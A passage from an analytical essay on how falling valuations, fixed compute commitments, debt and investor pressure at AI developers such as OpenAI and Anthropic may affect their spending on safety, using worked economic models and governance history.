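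OpenAI lowered its target, but this was not a down round, because the November valuation of $1.25 trillion is 47% above March's $852 billion. Investors who bought in March therefore had a gain on paper, though a smaller one than they might have expected in September. Some investors think OpenAI may have to accept less than $1.25 trillion when it lists, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*. In that case, those who bought in November would lose money on paper, while those who bought in March could still be ahead.

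In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. With losses of about $3.6 billion a month, the original $30 billion would have lasted a little over eight months, and $11 billion lasts three.

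These figures show only the scale of the problem, because an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, as Exame pointed out, and OpenAI also has whatever remains of the $122 billion that investors committed in March. The company told investors that it expected revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026. The shortfall of late 2026 may not force it to cut anything if that forecast proves right, but if sales grow much more slowly, it will have to ask for more money from investors who have already shown some reluctance.

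A group from the United Arab Emirates was expected to be the largest investor in the round, and the deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. The option would not add to the payments OpenAI has to make, because the company would not be obliged to use it.

### What a down round sets off

Many preferred shareholders have anti-dilution protection, which compensates them if the firm later sells shares for less than they paid. The firm does not send them money. Instead, their preferred shares convert into more common shares than before. The number depends on a conversion price, which normally starts at what the investor paid:

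common shares received = money originally invested ÷ conversion price

The most common form of protection is the weighted average, which lowers the conversion price by an amount that depends on how many cheap shares the firm sells:

new price = old price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

- A is the number of shares before the new round, with preferred shares counted as if their owners had already converted them.
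- B is the number of shares that the new money would have bought at the old price.
- C is the number of shares that the firm really sells in the new round.

Suppose a firm with 100 million shares and an old price of $10 raises $100 million at $5 a share. That money would have bought 10 million shares at the old price (B) and buys 20 million at the new price (C). The new conversion price is $10 × (100 + 10) ÷ (100 + 20), or about $9.17.

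A full ratchet is much harsher, because it lowers the conversion price to the price of the new shares, here $5, even if the firm sells only a few of them. Suppose an early investor bought 20 million of the firm's 100 million shares for $200 million, and founders and employees own the other 80 million.

| | No protection | Weighted average | Full ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion price | $10 | $9.17 | $5 |
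| Early investor's shares after conversion | 20.0 million | 21.8 million | 40.0 million |
| Early investor owns | 16.7% | 17.9% | 28.6% |
| New investor owns | 16.7% | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Founders and employees own | 66.7% | 65.7% | 57.1% |

The weighted average reduces the founders' and employees' share of the firm by one percentage point, and the full ratchet reduces it by almost ten. The new investor also ends up with less than 16.7% of the firm, and will probably foresee this before signing. It can ask for an even lower price, which would trigger more compensation for the earlier investors, or refuse to invest unless they give up their protection. Some contracts include a pay-to-play clause, under which earlier investors lose certain rights unless they put money into the new round. The outcome therefore depends on negotiation, and a firm that is about to run out of cash negotiates from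 a weak position.

Weighted-average protection has little effect at a very large firm. If OpenAI sold $20 billion of shares at half its March price, and its March investors had this protection, their conversion price would fall by about 2%. A full ratchet would double the number of shares they received on conversion. OpenAI has not published the terms of its rounds, so outsiders cannot tell which would apply.

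None of this removes money from the firm, but it gives managers a reason to avoid a down round, since they usually own common shares. They can sell new shares at the old price with stronger liquidation preferences, which keeps the headline valuation up. They can also cut spending to make the firm's cash last until the price recovers. In that case a lower valuation reduces the budget without a down round, so a study of only firms with down rounds would exclude it.

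### Loans secured on shares

A large shareholder can borrow money and offer its shares as security. The lender will usually limit the loan to some fraction of the shares' value. Suppose an investor borrows $10 billion against $40 billion of shares in a private firm, which is 25% of their value, and promises to keep the loan at no more than 35%. If the shares drop to $25 billion, the loan is 40% of their value, and the investor must repay $1.25 billion or offer more security.

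Although the firm owes the lender nothing, its shareholder now has less money for the next funding round and may want the firm to list soon so that the shareholder can sell some shares. This matters most to a firm that depends on a few backers. OpenAI had received about $65 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank and about $30 billion from Nvidia, according to CNBC's David Faber in Asianet Newsable. OpenAI would struggle to replace an investor of that size quickly.

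If the lender relies on an outdated estimate of the shares' value, it may ask for nothing for months and then demand a large repayment after a new funding round reveals the lower value. The shareholder would then be short of money just as the firm was looking for investors.

A firm can also borrow in its own name. Lenders care mostly about its cash and sales, but a lower valuation would make it harder for the firm to repay them by selling new shares, so they may charge more. Anthropic's bonds were rated BB+ in autumn 2026, one notch below investment grade, and Mowshowitz thought its junior debt, which is repaid after other loans, was trading at about 8.5%. If OpenAI borrowed the $10 billion it had removed from its target at that rate, it would pay $850 million a year in interest. Without a credit rating, it would probably pay more. Unlike shareholders, lenders expect their interest even in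 bad years, so the loan would postpone the pressure on the budget and later increase it.

### Staff who receive shares as pay

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares or in options to buy shares, and a fall in the share price reduces the value of options by a larger percentage than the value of shares. An engineer with options to buy at $20 gains $30 a share when the shares are worth $50. If the price halves to $25, the gain falls by 83% to $5. Below $20, the options are worth nothing unless the price recovers, and an offer from a rival laboratory looks much better.

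Managers who want to keep staff after a fall in valuation can grant more shares or pay more cash. OpenAI's share-based pay of $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 equals $10.4 billion a year, or about 0.8% of a company worth $1.25 trillion. At a valuation of $426 billion, the same pay would take 2.4% of the company each year. If staff insisted on cash instead, the adjusted operating loss would rise by about 24%, from $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion a quarter. That cash would come out of the same budget that funds safety research.

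Shares are also useful to employees only if they can sell them, which at a private firm usually means waiting for a tender offer. When a firm cancels an offer funded by outside buyers, its own cash does not change, but staff who had planned to buy a house or pay a tax bill with the proceeds no longer have that money. A cancelled sale can therefore lead staff to leave even if the estimated value of the shares stays the same. Anthropic has had a public share price since November 2026, and its employees can sell when their lock-up terms allow it. OpenAI's employees will have to wait for a tender offer or a listing, which may make it harder for OpenAI to compete for the same people.

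Employees who own a lot of shares can press managers from inside the firm by asking for a tender offer, favouring an early listing, or complaining about a decision that may lower the price. This may put safety researchers in an awkward position, because recommending that a product be held back may reduce the value of their own savings and those of their colleagues. But they also lose money if an accident ruins the firm, and some joined because of its stated purpose, so it is hard to predict from their shares alone which way they will lean.

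In autumn 2026, OpenAI's staff had little reason to leave on these grounds, because shares received at the March price had gained about 47% at the new valuation. Staff would be more likely to leave if OpenAI listed well below $1.25 trillion, particularly those who had joined shortly before the listing.

### How fixed commitments concentrate the cuts

A firm that runs short of money cannot cut everything equally, because it has already promised to pay for some of it. If it has committed 80% of its budget under long contracts and must reduce the total by 10%, it has to halve the remainder. The general rule is:

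cut to the flexible part = cut to the whole budget ÷ flexible fraction of the budget

Staff, outside testers and short-term computing are usually in the flexible part. Chips that a firm has rented for ten years are not.

Anthropic has made some of the largest spending commitments of this kind. Financial Express reported from the company's revised prospectus that by 30 September 2026 it had agreed to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $320 billion of this was for purchases, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, so the remaining $575 billion or so was presumably for leases. Anthropic also estimated that it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed sum.

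These promises are very large compared with Anthropic's current business. Its computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. This implies a total of about $18.8 billion, of which about $9.8 billion fell in the third quarter. Even at the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take almost 23 years to spend $895.4 billion. It will have to pay much faster than that, because the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, counted around $450 billion of cloud computing agreements that run for seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. They include $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computers.

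If the whole $895.4 billion came due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $90 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion equals about $68 billion a year, and it has other expenses, so the plan works only if sales keep growing. Anthropic's customers have not committed to spending for that long. Its five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the prospectus warns that large customers may not keep spending at the same level. If those five had halved their spending in the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost about $2.1 billion of revenue, while its long computing contracts would have cost the same.

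Some contracts are easier to end. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments would total more than $43 billion over the full term, but Anthropic would owe only about $3.75 billion for the notice period if it left. The same clause lets SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, withdraw the computers. Flexible contracts can also be expensive. Short-term ones pushed Anthropic into an operating loss in the third quarter.

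A fixed contract sets how much a developer pays for chips, but its managers still decide how to use them, and their incentive to cut safety testing depends partly on customer demand. If customers want more computing than the developer has, safety tests take up chip time it could sell, so managers who need money have a reason to shorten them. If customers have left and some chips would otherwise sit idle, running safety tests on them costs little more than the electricity, so cancelling the tests saves almost nothing. Safety researchers' salaries and outside testers' fees are more vulnerable to cuts, because the firm saves cash as soon as it stops paying them.

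Anthropic could also put off any cut for a long time. At the end of June 2026 it held $131.7 billion, made up of $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, Mowshowitz noted. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive by $3.9 billion, so at that point it did not need its savings to cover losses. Its IPO in November then raised more than $100 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Exame, though Gulf News put the figure at $81.3 billion. The $131.7 billion alone would cover a shortfall of $20 billion a year for more than six years. But it would cover less than 15% of the $895.4 billion, and would last about 18 months if Anthropic had to pay $90 billion a year with no revenue. A fall in its share price would be unlikely to force cuts within a year. A long slump in sales could force them much sooner than its bank balance suggests, because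 the payments are due regardless of sales.

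## Why a firm's value changes its reason to pay for safety

A firm with plenty of cash may still spend less on safety when its value falls, because its owners then have less to lose from an accident. Economists developed this argument with electric utilities and chemical plants in mind, long before AI developers became a concern. Other theories predict similar cuts for different reasons, and some apply only to firms with large debts.

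### Owners can lose only what they own

Shareholders have limited liability, so if a firm owes more than it can pay, they lose their shares but not their other assets. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it would cause only $30,000 of damage. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

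For an AI developer worth $1 trillion, the problem arises only if an accident could cost more than that. Anthropic warned buyers of its shares about existential risks, so its managers evidently do not rule out such an accident.

A worked example shows how much the firm's value could matter. Let s be the firm's safety spending in billions of dollars, and suppose that:

chance of an accident = p0 × e^(−ks)

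Here p0 is the chance of an accident if the firm spends nothing, and k measures how well the spending works. With p0 = 10% and k = 0.5, each extra $1 billion removes about 39% of whatever chance remains. If an accident happens, the owners lose either the harm H or the whole value of the firm V, whichever is smaller. They therefore choose s to minimise:

s + p0 × e^(−ks) × min(V, H)

More spending raises the first term and lowers the second. The owners stop when another dollar of spending would save them exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at:

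s* = (1/k) × ln(k × p0 × min(V, H))

If this comes out negative, they spend nothing. The table assumes that an accident would cause $1,000 billion of harm.

| Value of the firm | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion or more | $7.8 billion | 0.2% | $2 billion |
| $800 billion | $7.4 billion | 0.25% | $2.5 billion |
| $400 billion | $6.0 billion | 0.5% | $5 billion |
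| $100 billion | $3.2 billion | 2% | $20 billion |
| $20 billion | $0 | 10% | $100 billion |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern is informative. Below $1,000 billion, each halving of the firm's value cuts safety spending by $1.4 billion and doubles the chance of an accident, until spending reaches zero. A fall from $1,000 billion to $800 billion saves $0.4 billion of spending and adds $0.5 billion of expected harm, so it does almost no net damage. A fall from $400 billion to $100 billion saves $2.8 billion and adds $15 billion of expected harm. The incentive is therefore most dangerous at firms that are worth little compared with the harm they could do.

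In this example, OpenAI's decision to lower its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion would not have affected safety spending, because both figures exceed the possible harm. If an accident could cost $10 trillion, the same change would reduce safety spending by about $0.2 billion.

A lower value can also change whether a firm releases a product at all. Suppose a new model would earn $7 billion and carries the risk in the table. For the owners of a firm worth $400 billion, safety spending and expected losses would total $8.0 billion, so they would hold the model back. For the owners of a firm worth $100 billion, the total would be $5.2 billion, so they would release it. Even with the best precautions, the model would cost society $9.8 billion, so nobody should release it unless its users would gain a lot more than they paid. Shavell treated this as a separate problem from carelessness,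 because a firm can be fairly careful while doing something it should not do at all.

### Which assumptions matter

The direction of the result depends on only three assumptions: an accident can cost more than the firm is worth, the owners don't have to pay the excess, and the managers act in the owners' financial interest. The formula leaves out non-financial reasons to be careful, such as a founder's horror at the thought of killing people.

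The size of the effect depends much more on guesses about how well safety spending prevents accidents. If the chance of an accident is instead p0 ÷ (1 + ks), the first dollar of safety spending works just as well as before, but later dollars achieve less. A fall in the firm's value from $1,000 billion to $400 billion would then cut safety spending by 43% instead of 23%. With the original curve but safety spending a tenth as effective, owners would spend $32 billion if they bore all the harm, $14 billion if the firm were worth $400 billion, and nothing if it were worth $100 billion. Nobody has measured such a curve for AI, so a regulator can't use the example to predict how much a particular developer would cut.

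The effect of a firm's value on safety spending also depends on the liability rule. The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose courts require the full $7.8 billion of safety spending. The owners of a firm worth $400 billion would comply, because spending only $6.0 billion would cost them $8.0 billion on average, including the risk of losing the firm. Below a value of about $368 billion, negligence becomes cheaper than compliance, and safety spending drops at once from $7.8 billion to $5.8 billion. A negligence rule can therefore keep safety spending steady through a large fall in value, after which a small further fall can cause a sharp cut.

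This depends on courts knowing how much care to require, which seems optimistic for a new technology. Economists also disagree about whether negligence rules work better than strict liability when safety costs money. In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) found that negligence rules lead to proper care over a wider range of wealth, while *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concluded that strict liability produces more care.

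Insurance could stop a firm's value from affecting its safety spending, but owners have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought insurance for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover harm he would never have had to pay for. A government could make insurance compulsory. If insurers could check a firm's precautions and price accordingly, the firm in the example would spend the full $7.8 billion on safety and pay a fair premium of $2 billion, whatever its value. If insurers could not check, the firm would have no reason to spend anything on safety, and a fair premium would be $100 billion. A government could also let only firms with large assets do dangerous work, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warned that this may exclude some firms that should be allowed to operate.

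V is what the owners would actually lose, not the headline valuation or a fund's mark. If investors become pessimistic but managers think the investors are wrong, the managers may keep protecting the firm because they believe it is worth as much as before.

### When victims pay for part of the precautions

Shavell treated care as effort, such as paying attention, which costs no money. He mentioned in a footnote that buying safety measures leaves a firm less money to compensate victims, but called the effect unimportant. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that once this effect is included, a firm that may go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little, and a richer firm does not always take more.

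Suppose a firm is going to lose everything if it has an accident. If it spends another dollar on safety and the accident happens anyway, its victims receive a dollar less and its owners are no worse off. The dollar costs the owners something only if there is no accident. With a 20% chance of an accident, a dollar of safety therefore costs them 80 cents on average. Against this, every dollar the firm has already spent leaves less for the owners to protect. In the simplified version by Miceli and Segerson, with p for the chance of an accident at the chosen level of spending, the owners stop at the point where:

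k × p × (V − s) = 1 − p

In the AI example this makes almost no difference. When the firm is worth $100 billion or more, the chance of an accident is about 2% or less, so the discount on safety is at most two cents in the dollar. Safety spending is lower than in the table by less than $0.03 billion.

A firm's value matters much more when the firm is small and its business is very dangerous. For example, a haulage company might have a 50% chance of causing a $100 million chemical spill and be able to halve that chance by spending $17.3 million, which is the best amount for society.

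| Value of the company | Safety spending if care is only effort | Safety spending if care uses up cash |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $17.3 million | $17.3 million |
| $110 million | $17.3 million | $20.7 million |
| $60 million | $4.6 million | $10.1 million |

When the company's value falls from $150 million to $110 million, its owners spend more on safety, because some of that money would otherwise go to the victims of a spill. When it falls to $60 million, they spend less than they should, though over twice as much as they would if precautions took only effort and no money. Beard's objection is therefore serious for firms that are quite likely to have a ruinous accident. It applies to AI developers only if a catastrophe is fairly likely even after they take precautions, as some people think.

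### Debts and other fixed claims

Lenders can also suffer losses that owners escape. Jensen and Meckling (1976) pointed out that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000. The owner would look for projects with a small chance of an enormous profit, since the lenders would bear nearly all the losses. Economists call this risk-shifting.

Suppose a firm owes $100 million and can choose between two plans that cost the same. The cautious plan will certainly bring in $120 million. The gamble, such as rushing out an untested product, has an equal chance of bringing in $200 million or nothing.

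| | Cautious plan | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Total value produced | $120 million | $100 million |
| Owners' share if the firm has no other assets | $20 million | $50 million |
| Owners' share if it has $200 million of other assets | $220 million | $200 million |

When the firm has other assets, its owners have something to lose and prefer the cautious plan. If those assets become worthless, the owners prefer the gamble, even though it is worth $20 million less in total. The theory of risk-shifting therefore predicts that a fall in a firm's value leads to more dangerous decisions only when that value comes close to what the firm owes.

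Lenders know this and can charge more interest or write limits on the firm's behaviour into the loan. Jensen and Meckling argued that the owners bear the cost of these protections when they borrow. Future victims of an accident will also be owed money, but they never signed a contract in which they could have asked for a higher price or a safer plan.

Debt can also stop owners from making worthwhile investments, a problem economists call debt overhang. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, showed that a firm with risky debts will sometimes turn down a profitable investment because most of the gain would go to its lenders. He counted maintenance and employee training among such investments, and both can prevent accidents. Suppose a plant owes $100 million and will be worth $80 million when the debt is due. A $10 million safety system would raise the plant's value by $25 million,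 to $105 million. The owners would refuse to buy it because the lenders would take $100 million, leaving the owners with $5 million for the $10 million they spent. If the plant were worth $150 million without the system, the owners would receive the whole $25 million gain and would buy it.

The lenders could pay for the system themselves or forgive some of the debt, but they would have to find out whether the system was worth buying, and the managers know more about that than the lenders do. Myers also thought it practically impossible to write a contract that forced a firm to make every worthwhile investment.

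Neither theory applies to a firm with no debts or similar obligations, but preferred shares can create such obligations even at a private firm with few loans. They put venture investors ahead of the entrepreneur in a liquidation, as Ippolito noted in *Preferred Stock in Venture Capital Financing* (2007), so a founder with common shares is in much the same position as the owner of an indebted firm. If a laboratory has raised $2 billion in preferred shares and its value falls from $12 billion to $2.1 billion, its founders have almost nothing left to lose and so have little reason to avoid large risks. OpenAI is probably far from this point, because the $122 billion its investors committed in March 2026 is small next to a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

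Long contracts for computing power are another fixed claim, and Anthropic's commitments come to about $895 billion. If its sales collapsed, its suppliers would be in much the same position as lenders, and some of the benefit of any new safety measure would go to them. This is a remote concern while Anthropic's market value is above $1 trillion, but it would matter if its sales and share price fell sharply at the same time.

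### Making results look good before the next sale of shares

Managers may also cut safety to make their firm look more valuable than it is, even if the firm has no debt. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) describes managers who can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by running down customer service or skipping an investment that outsiders cannot see. Investors expect this and adjust for it when they estimate the firm's value. Managers do it anyway, because investors would assume the profit was inflated even if it wasn't, and an honest firm would look less valuable than it is.

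Stein's formula for the most that managers will give up next year to show another dollar of profit now is:

[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − π)] × [1 + π × a ÷ r]

- r is the return that shareholders require.
- π is the fraction of their shares that the managers expect to sell soon. It also represents how badly the firm needs to sell new shares.
- a is how strongly this year's profit affects investors' forecasts, from 0 to 1.

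When the required return is 10% and there are no plans to sell shares, managers will give up as much as $1.10 next year for a dollar today, as they should. If π is 10% and a is 0.5, they will give up as much as $1.83. They would therefore cancel a safety measure that returned 80% in a year, because this year's results would include its cost but not its benefit.

In Stein's theory, the danger comes from a shortage of cash, which forces a firm to rely on new shareholders, rather than from a lower valuation itself. A firm whose value falls while it has years of cash in the bank should therefore behave normally. The effect is also weaker at start-ups, whose current profits are a poor guide to their future. A money manager told Stein that analysts of young technology firms joke, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic reported an operating profit for the second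 quarter of 2026, so it may be reaching the stage at which investors start to worry about earnings.

Safety spending is vulnerable to investor pressure because outsiders can rarely find it in the accounts. Stein described a case in which a change in accounting rules seems to have reduced investment. Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer, had a subsidiary that invested in small technology firms. Until the rules changed in 1985, those firms' losses did not reduce Analog's reported profits. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984 but only $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's spending on its own research kept growing. After the change, Analog reported the small firms' losses separately from its other operating expenses. Stein thought this might have eased the pressure, but the subsidiary's investments fell anyway. One company's figures don't prove much, but they give little reason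 to think that a developer could protect its safety budget just by reporting it separately.

Managers at a young firm may need to impress their existing investors, because venture funds often pay in stages and can stop funding the firm between them. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, showed that this gives an entrepreneur a reason to make short-term results look better than they are. Engineers at an AI laboratory might spend the last months before a funding decision on an impressive demonstration and postpone safety tests until after the decision. The temptation to do this should be stronger if the firm's value has fallen and its investors are thinking of leaving.

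One remedy in the same theory is to give investors securities they can convert into shares. An entrepreneur who exaggerates then makes investors less likely to leave but more likely to convert and take a large part of the company. If the terms are well designed, the risk of conversion is enough to stop the exaggeration. An earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), found that an entrepreneur with an ordinary mixture of debt and shares would always exaggerate. The convertible preferred shares that venture funds normally buy may therefore prevent some of the problem, although their terms are negotiated for many other reasons.

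Investors can have their own reasons to hurry. Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, argued that young venture firms list companies early because they need a success to show when they raise their next fund. Among 433 listings, companies with young venture backers were younger at listing and had more underpriced shares than those with established backers. Later studies disagree about how general this pattern is.

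Grandstanding does not depend on debt, and a fall in value could strengthen or weaken it. A young fund might hurry to list a company before the price drops further, or wait because a listing at a low price would impress no one. Its link to safety is also indirect, because a company can list without releasing anything new. The pressure is probably weaker at OpenAI, whose largest backers include SoftBank and Nvidia, than at a small laboratory that relies on a fund with no successes yet.

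### What pushes the other way

Customers may pay for safety, which makes it cheaper for the owners. If each dollar of safety spending brings in 30 cents of extra profit, a firm worth $400 billion in the worked example would spend $6.7 billion instead of $6.0 billion. To bring it up to the ideal $7.8 billion, customers would have to contribute 60 cents in the dollar. At a value of $100 billion, they would have to contribute 90 cents. In general they must cover:

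1 − V ÷ H

A hospital or bank may well pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its records. It has much less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers, such as safeguards against using the model to make a weapon. But when a firm's value falls because customers have stopped trusting it, better safety may be the quickest way to win back sales.

Protecting future profits is another reason for owners to pay for safety. Suppose an accident would do only $5 billion of harm to outsiders but would drive away a developer's customers and end its business. In the worked example, the owners of a firm worth $400 billion would spend nothing on safety if they had to pay only for the harm, but they spend $6.0 billion because they would lose the whole firm. This could make a highly valued AI developer more careful than the law requires, because so much of its value comes from profits its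 owners hope to make years from now. Myers distinguished between the assets a firm already has and its opportunities to make good investments later. An accident can destroy those opportunities even if it damages none of the firm's computers.

But this reason to pay for safety weakens when a firm's value falls. At a valuation of $100 billion, the same owners would spend $3.2 billion, and a firm that will run out of money next month has hardly any future to protect. A high valuation can therefore encourage caution, but that encouragement weakens as the valuation falls, just when the firm's other incentives are also getting worse.

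Investors who own shares in many companies might want more safety than a founder whose whole fortune is in one. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of an AI developer and 1% of every other company, and half of the $1,000 billion of harm would fall on those other companies. Suppose also that victims would share the developer's value in proportion to their losses. If the developer is worth $400 billion, the other companies lose $500 billion and get $200 billion back. Including the developer's own $400 billion, the fund's companies lose $700 billion, and the fund would want the developer to spend $7.1 billion on safety. If the developer is worth $100 billion, the fund would still want $6.6 billion, while an owner with no other investments would want only $3.2 billion. The fund's preference barely depends on the developer's value because most of what it could lose is in the other companies.

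Few investors in private AI developers are that broadly invested. A venture fund may own thirty young companies and expect most to fail, so it can accept a gamble more easily than a founder can. Its interest in safety depends on whether an accident at one company would also damage its other investments. An investor that owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic might lose money on both if an accident at one led governments to restrict the whole industry. It would therefore have a reason to want more safety at each, but it would also gain if either released a profitable model sooner.

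## What outside shareholders can demand, and what limits them

Managers run a firm and directors supervise them. An outside shareholder who wants the firm to spend less on safety, or to release a product sooner, has to influence one group or the other through votes, contracts or money. A few firms have given people with no financial stake the power to overrule investors.

### How shareholders can press a firm

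A board seat gives an investor the most direct influence. Directors approve budgets and can dismiss the chief executive, so a majority of them could shrink a safety team or replace a manager who refuses to release a model. The other directors can outvote one investor's representative, but the representative still sees internal plans and can argue for an earlier release. Some investors may send only an observer, who attends meetings without a vote.

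Holders of preferred shares can often veto changes to the firm's charter, a sale of the firm, or new shares that get paid ahead of theirs. Some contracts also let them veto the annual budget, which would let an investor block safety spending directly. The other vetoes matter mostly in bargaining. If a firm with three months of cash needs an investor's consent to a new funding round, the investor could agree on condition that managers cancel a planned delay. These vetoes usually end when the firm goes public and the preferred shares convert to common shares.

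Investors can also promise money and pay it in stages. A payment that depends on a product being ready, like part of SoftBank's investment in the self-driving car firm Cruise, gives managers a reason to hurry. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), cites Gad Weiss's argument that venture funds can use staged payments to make an AI start-up prioritize safety less. Weiss thinks technology companies with influence over a start-up can do the same.

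An investor needs no votes or special rights to refuse to join the next funding round, and can refuse for any reason unless it has already promised the money. The threat of refusal is stronger when the firm has less cash left.

Some shareholders also supply a developer's computing power and could threaten to withhold it. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025). Microsoft and Nvidia also bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside Anthropic's listing, as did Alphabet, AMD, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). If a supplier refused to provide more chips, the developer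 would have to ration those it has, and safety tests would compete with paying customers for them. But the supplier would lose sales and damage its own investment. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering price, and each expects more than $100 billion from its computing contracts, so either would put a lot of its own money at risk by refusing.

Finally, shareholders can sue. They might claim that directors wasted the company's money by holding back a profitable product, or that directors ignored a danger and so caused a costly accident. The threat of a lawsuit can push a firm toward more caution or less. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who was not suing as an investor, accused its leaders of breaking a founding agreement. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a federal jury ruled against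 him on 18 May 2026.

### What OpenAI's investors asked for

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its business into a subsidiary that could accept investors, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The terms gave those investors little power. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. The subsidiary also capped investors' profits at a multiple of what they had put in, and any further profit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

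On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It was apparently worried, among other things, that he was bringing products to market too quickly and telling the board too little, though Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may simply not have liked him. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary but learned of the decision only moments before. It publicly said it supported OpenAI and privately pressed for Altman's return. The venture fund Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. Thrive had been preparing to lead a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, so many employees stood to lose a chance to sell their shares.

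The investors could not legally reverse the decision, and their appeals did not change the board's mind at first. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the board that it could not have a duty to let the company fail, and one director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On 19 November the directors appointed another interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and his colleagues would join it, and the next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow unless the board resigned. The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned, three of the four directors who had dismissed him left, and Microsoft gained the right to appoint a board observer.

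The order of events suggests that the directors feared losing the staff more than they feared the investors. But the two pressures are hard to separate, because Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to quit believable. The employees also owned valuable shares, as Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* pointed out, and unlike any outside shareholder, they could leave the company with nobody to run it.

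In the next two years investors applied pressure through the terms of their funding instead. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investors could turn this money into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. OpenAI would then have owed $6.6 billion while still losing money. That December it announced a plan to remove the profit cap and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit would have kept a large stake but lost control.

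SoftBank's condition in 2025 put more money at stake. It led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI but could cut the total to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. SoftBank wanted OpenAI to replace its capped-profit subsidiary with an ordinary for-profit company, and Fried and Reiter think this demand was at least part of the reason OpenAI restructured.

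OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it does much of its business. After talking to them, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. Investors had got rid of the cap on their returns, but the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appointed every director.

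### Demands about structure and demands about safety

All these demands were about who ran OpenAI, what legal form it took and how much profit its investors could keep. In Fried and Reiter's account, no investor asks OpenAI to cut a safety budget or bring forward a release. This is weak evidence that none did, because investors and managers talk in private and OpenAI does not publish its contracts.

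Demands about structure can still affect safety. In 2023 the investors wanted Altman back, but they also got rid of directors who had worried about how fast he was moving. Some of the researchers thought to care most about safety later left to start competing firms. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result. However, two of those researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, had signed the employees' letter.

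Removing a profit cap also changes which risks attract investors. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and the firm can follow a cautious plan that is certain to make the stake worth $10 billion, or take a gamble that has a 20% chance of making it worth $60 billion and otherwise makes it worthless. If returns are capped at ten times the investment, the gamble is worth an average of $2 billion to the investor, so the investor will prefer the cautious plan. Without the cap, the gamble is worth an average of $12 billion, which is more than the cautious plan. An investor who never mentions safety could therefore make a firm's owners more willing to take risks by negotiating better financial terms.

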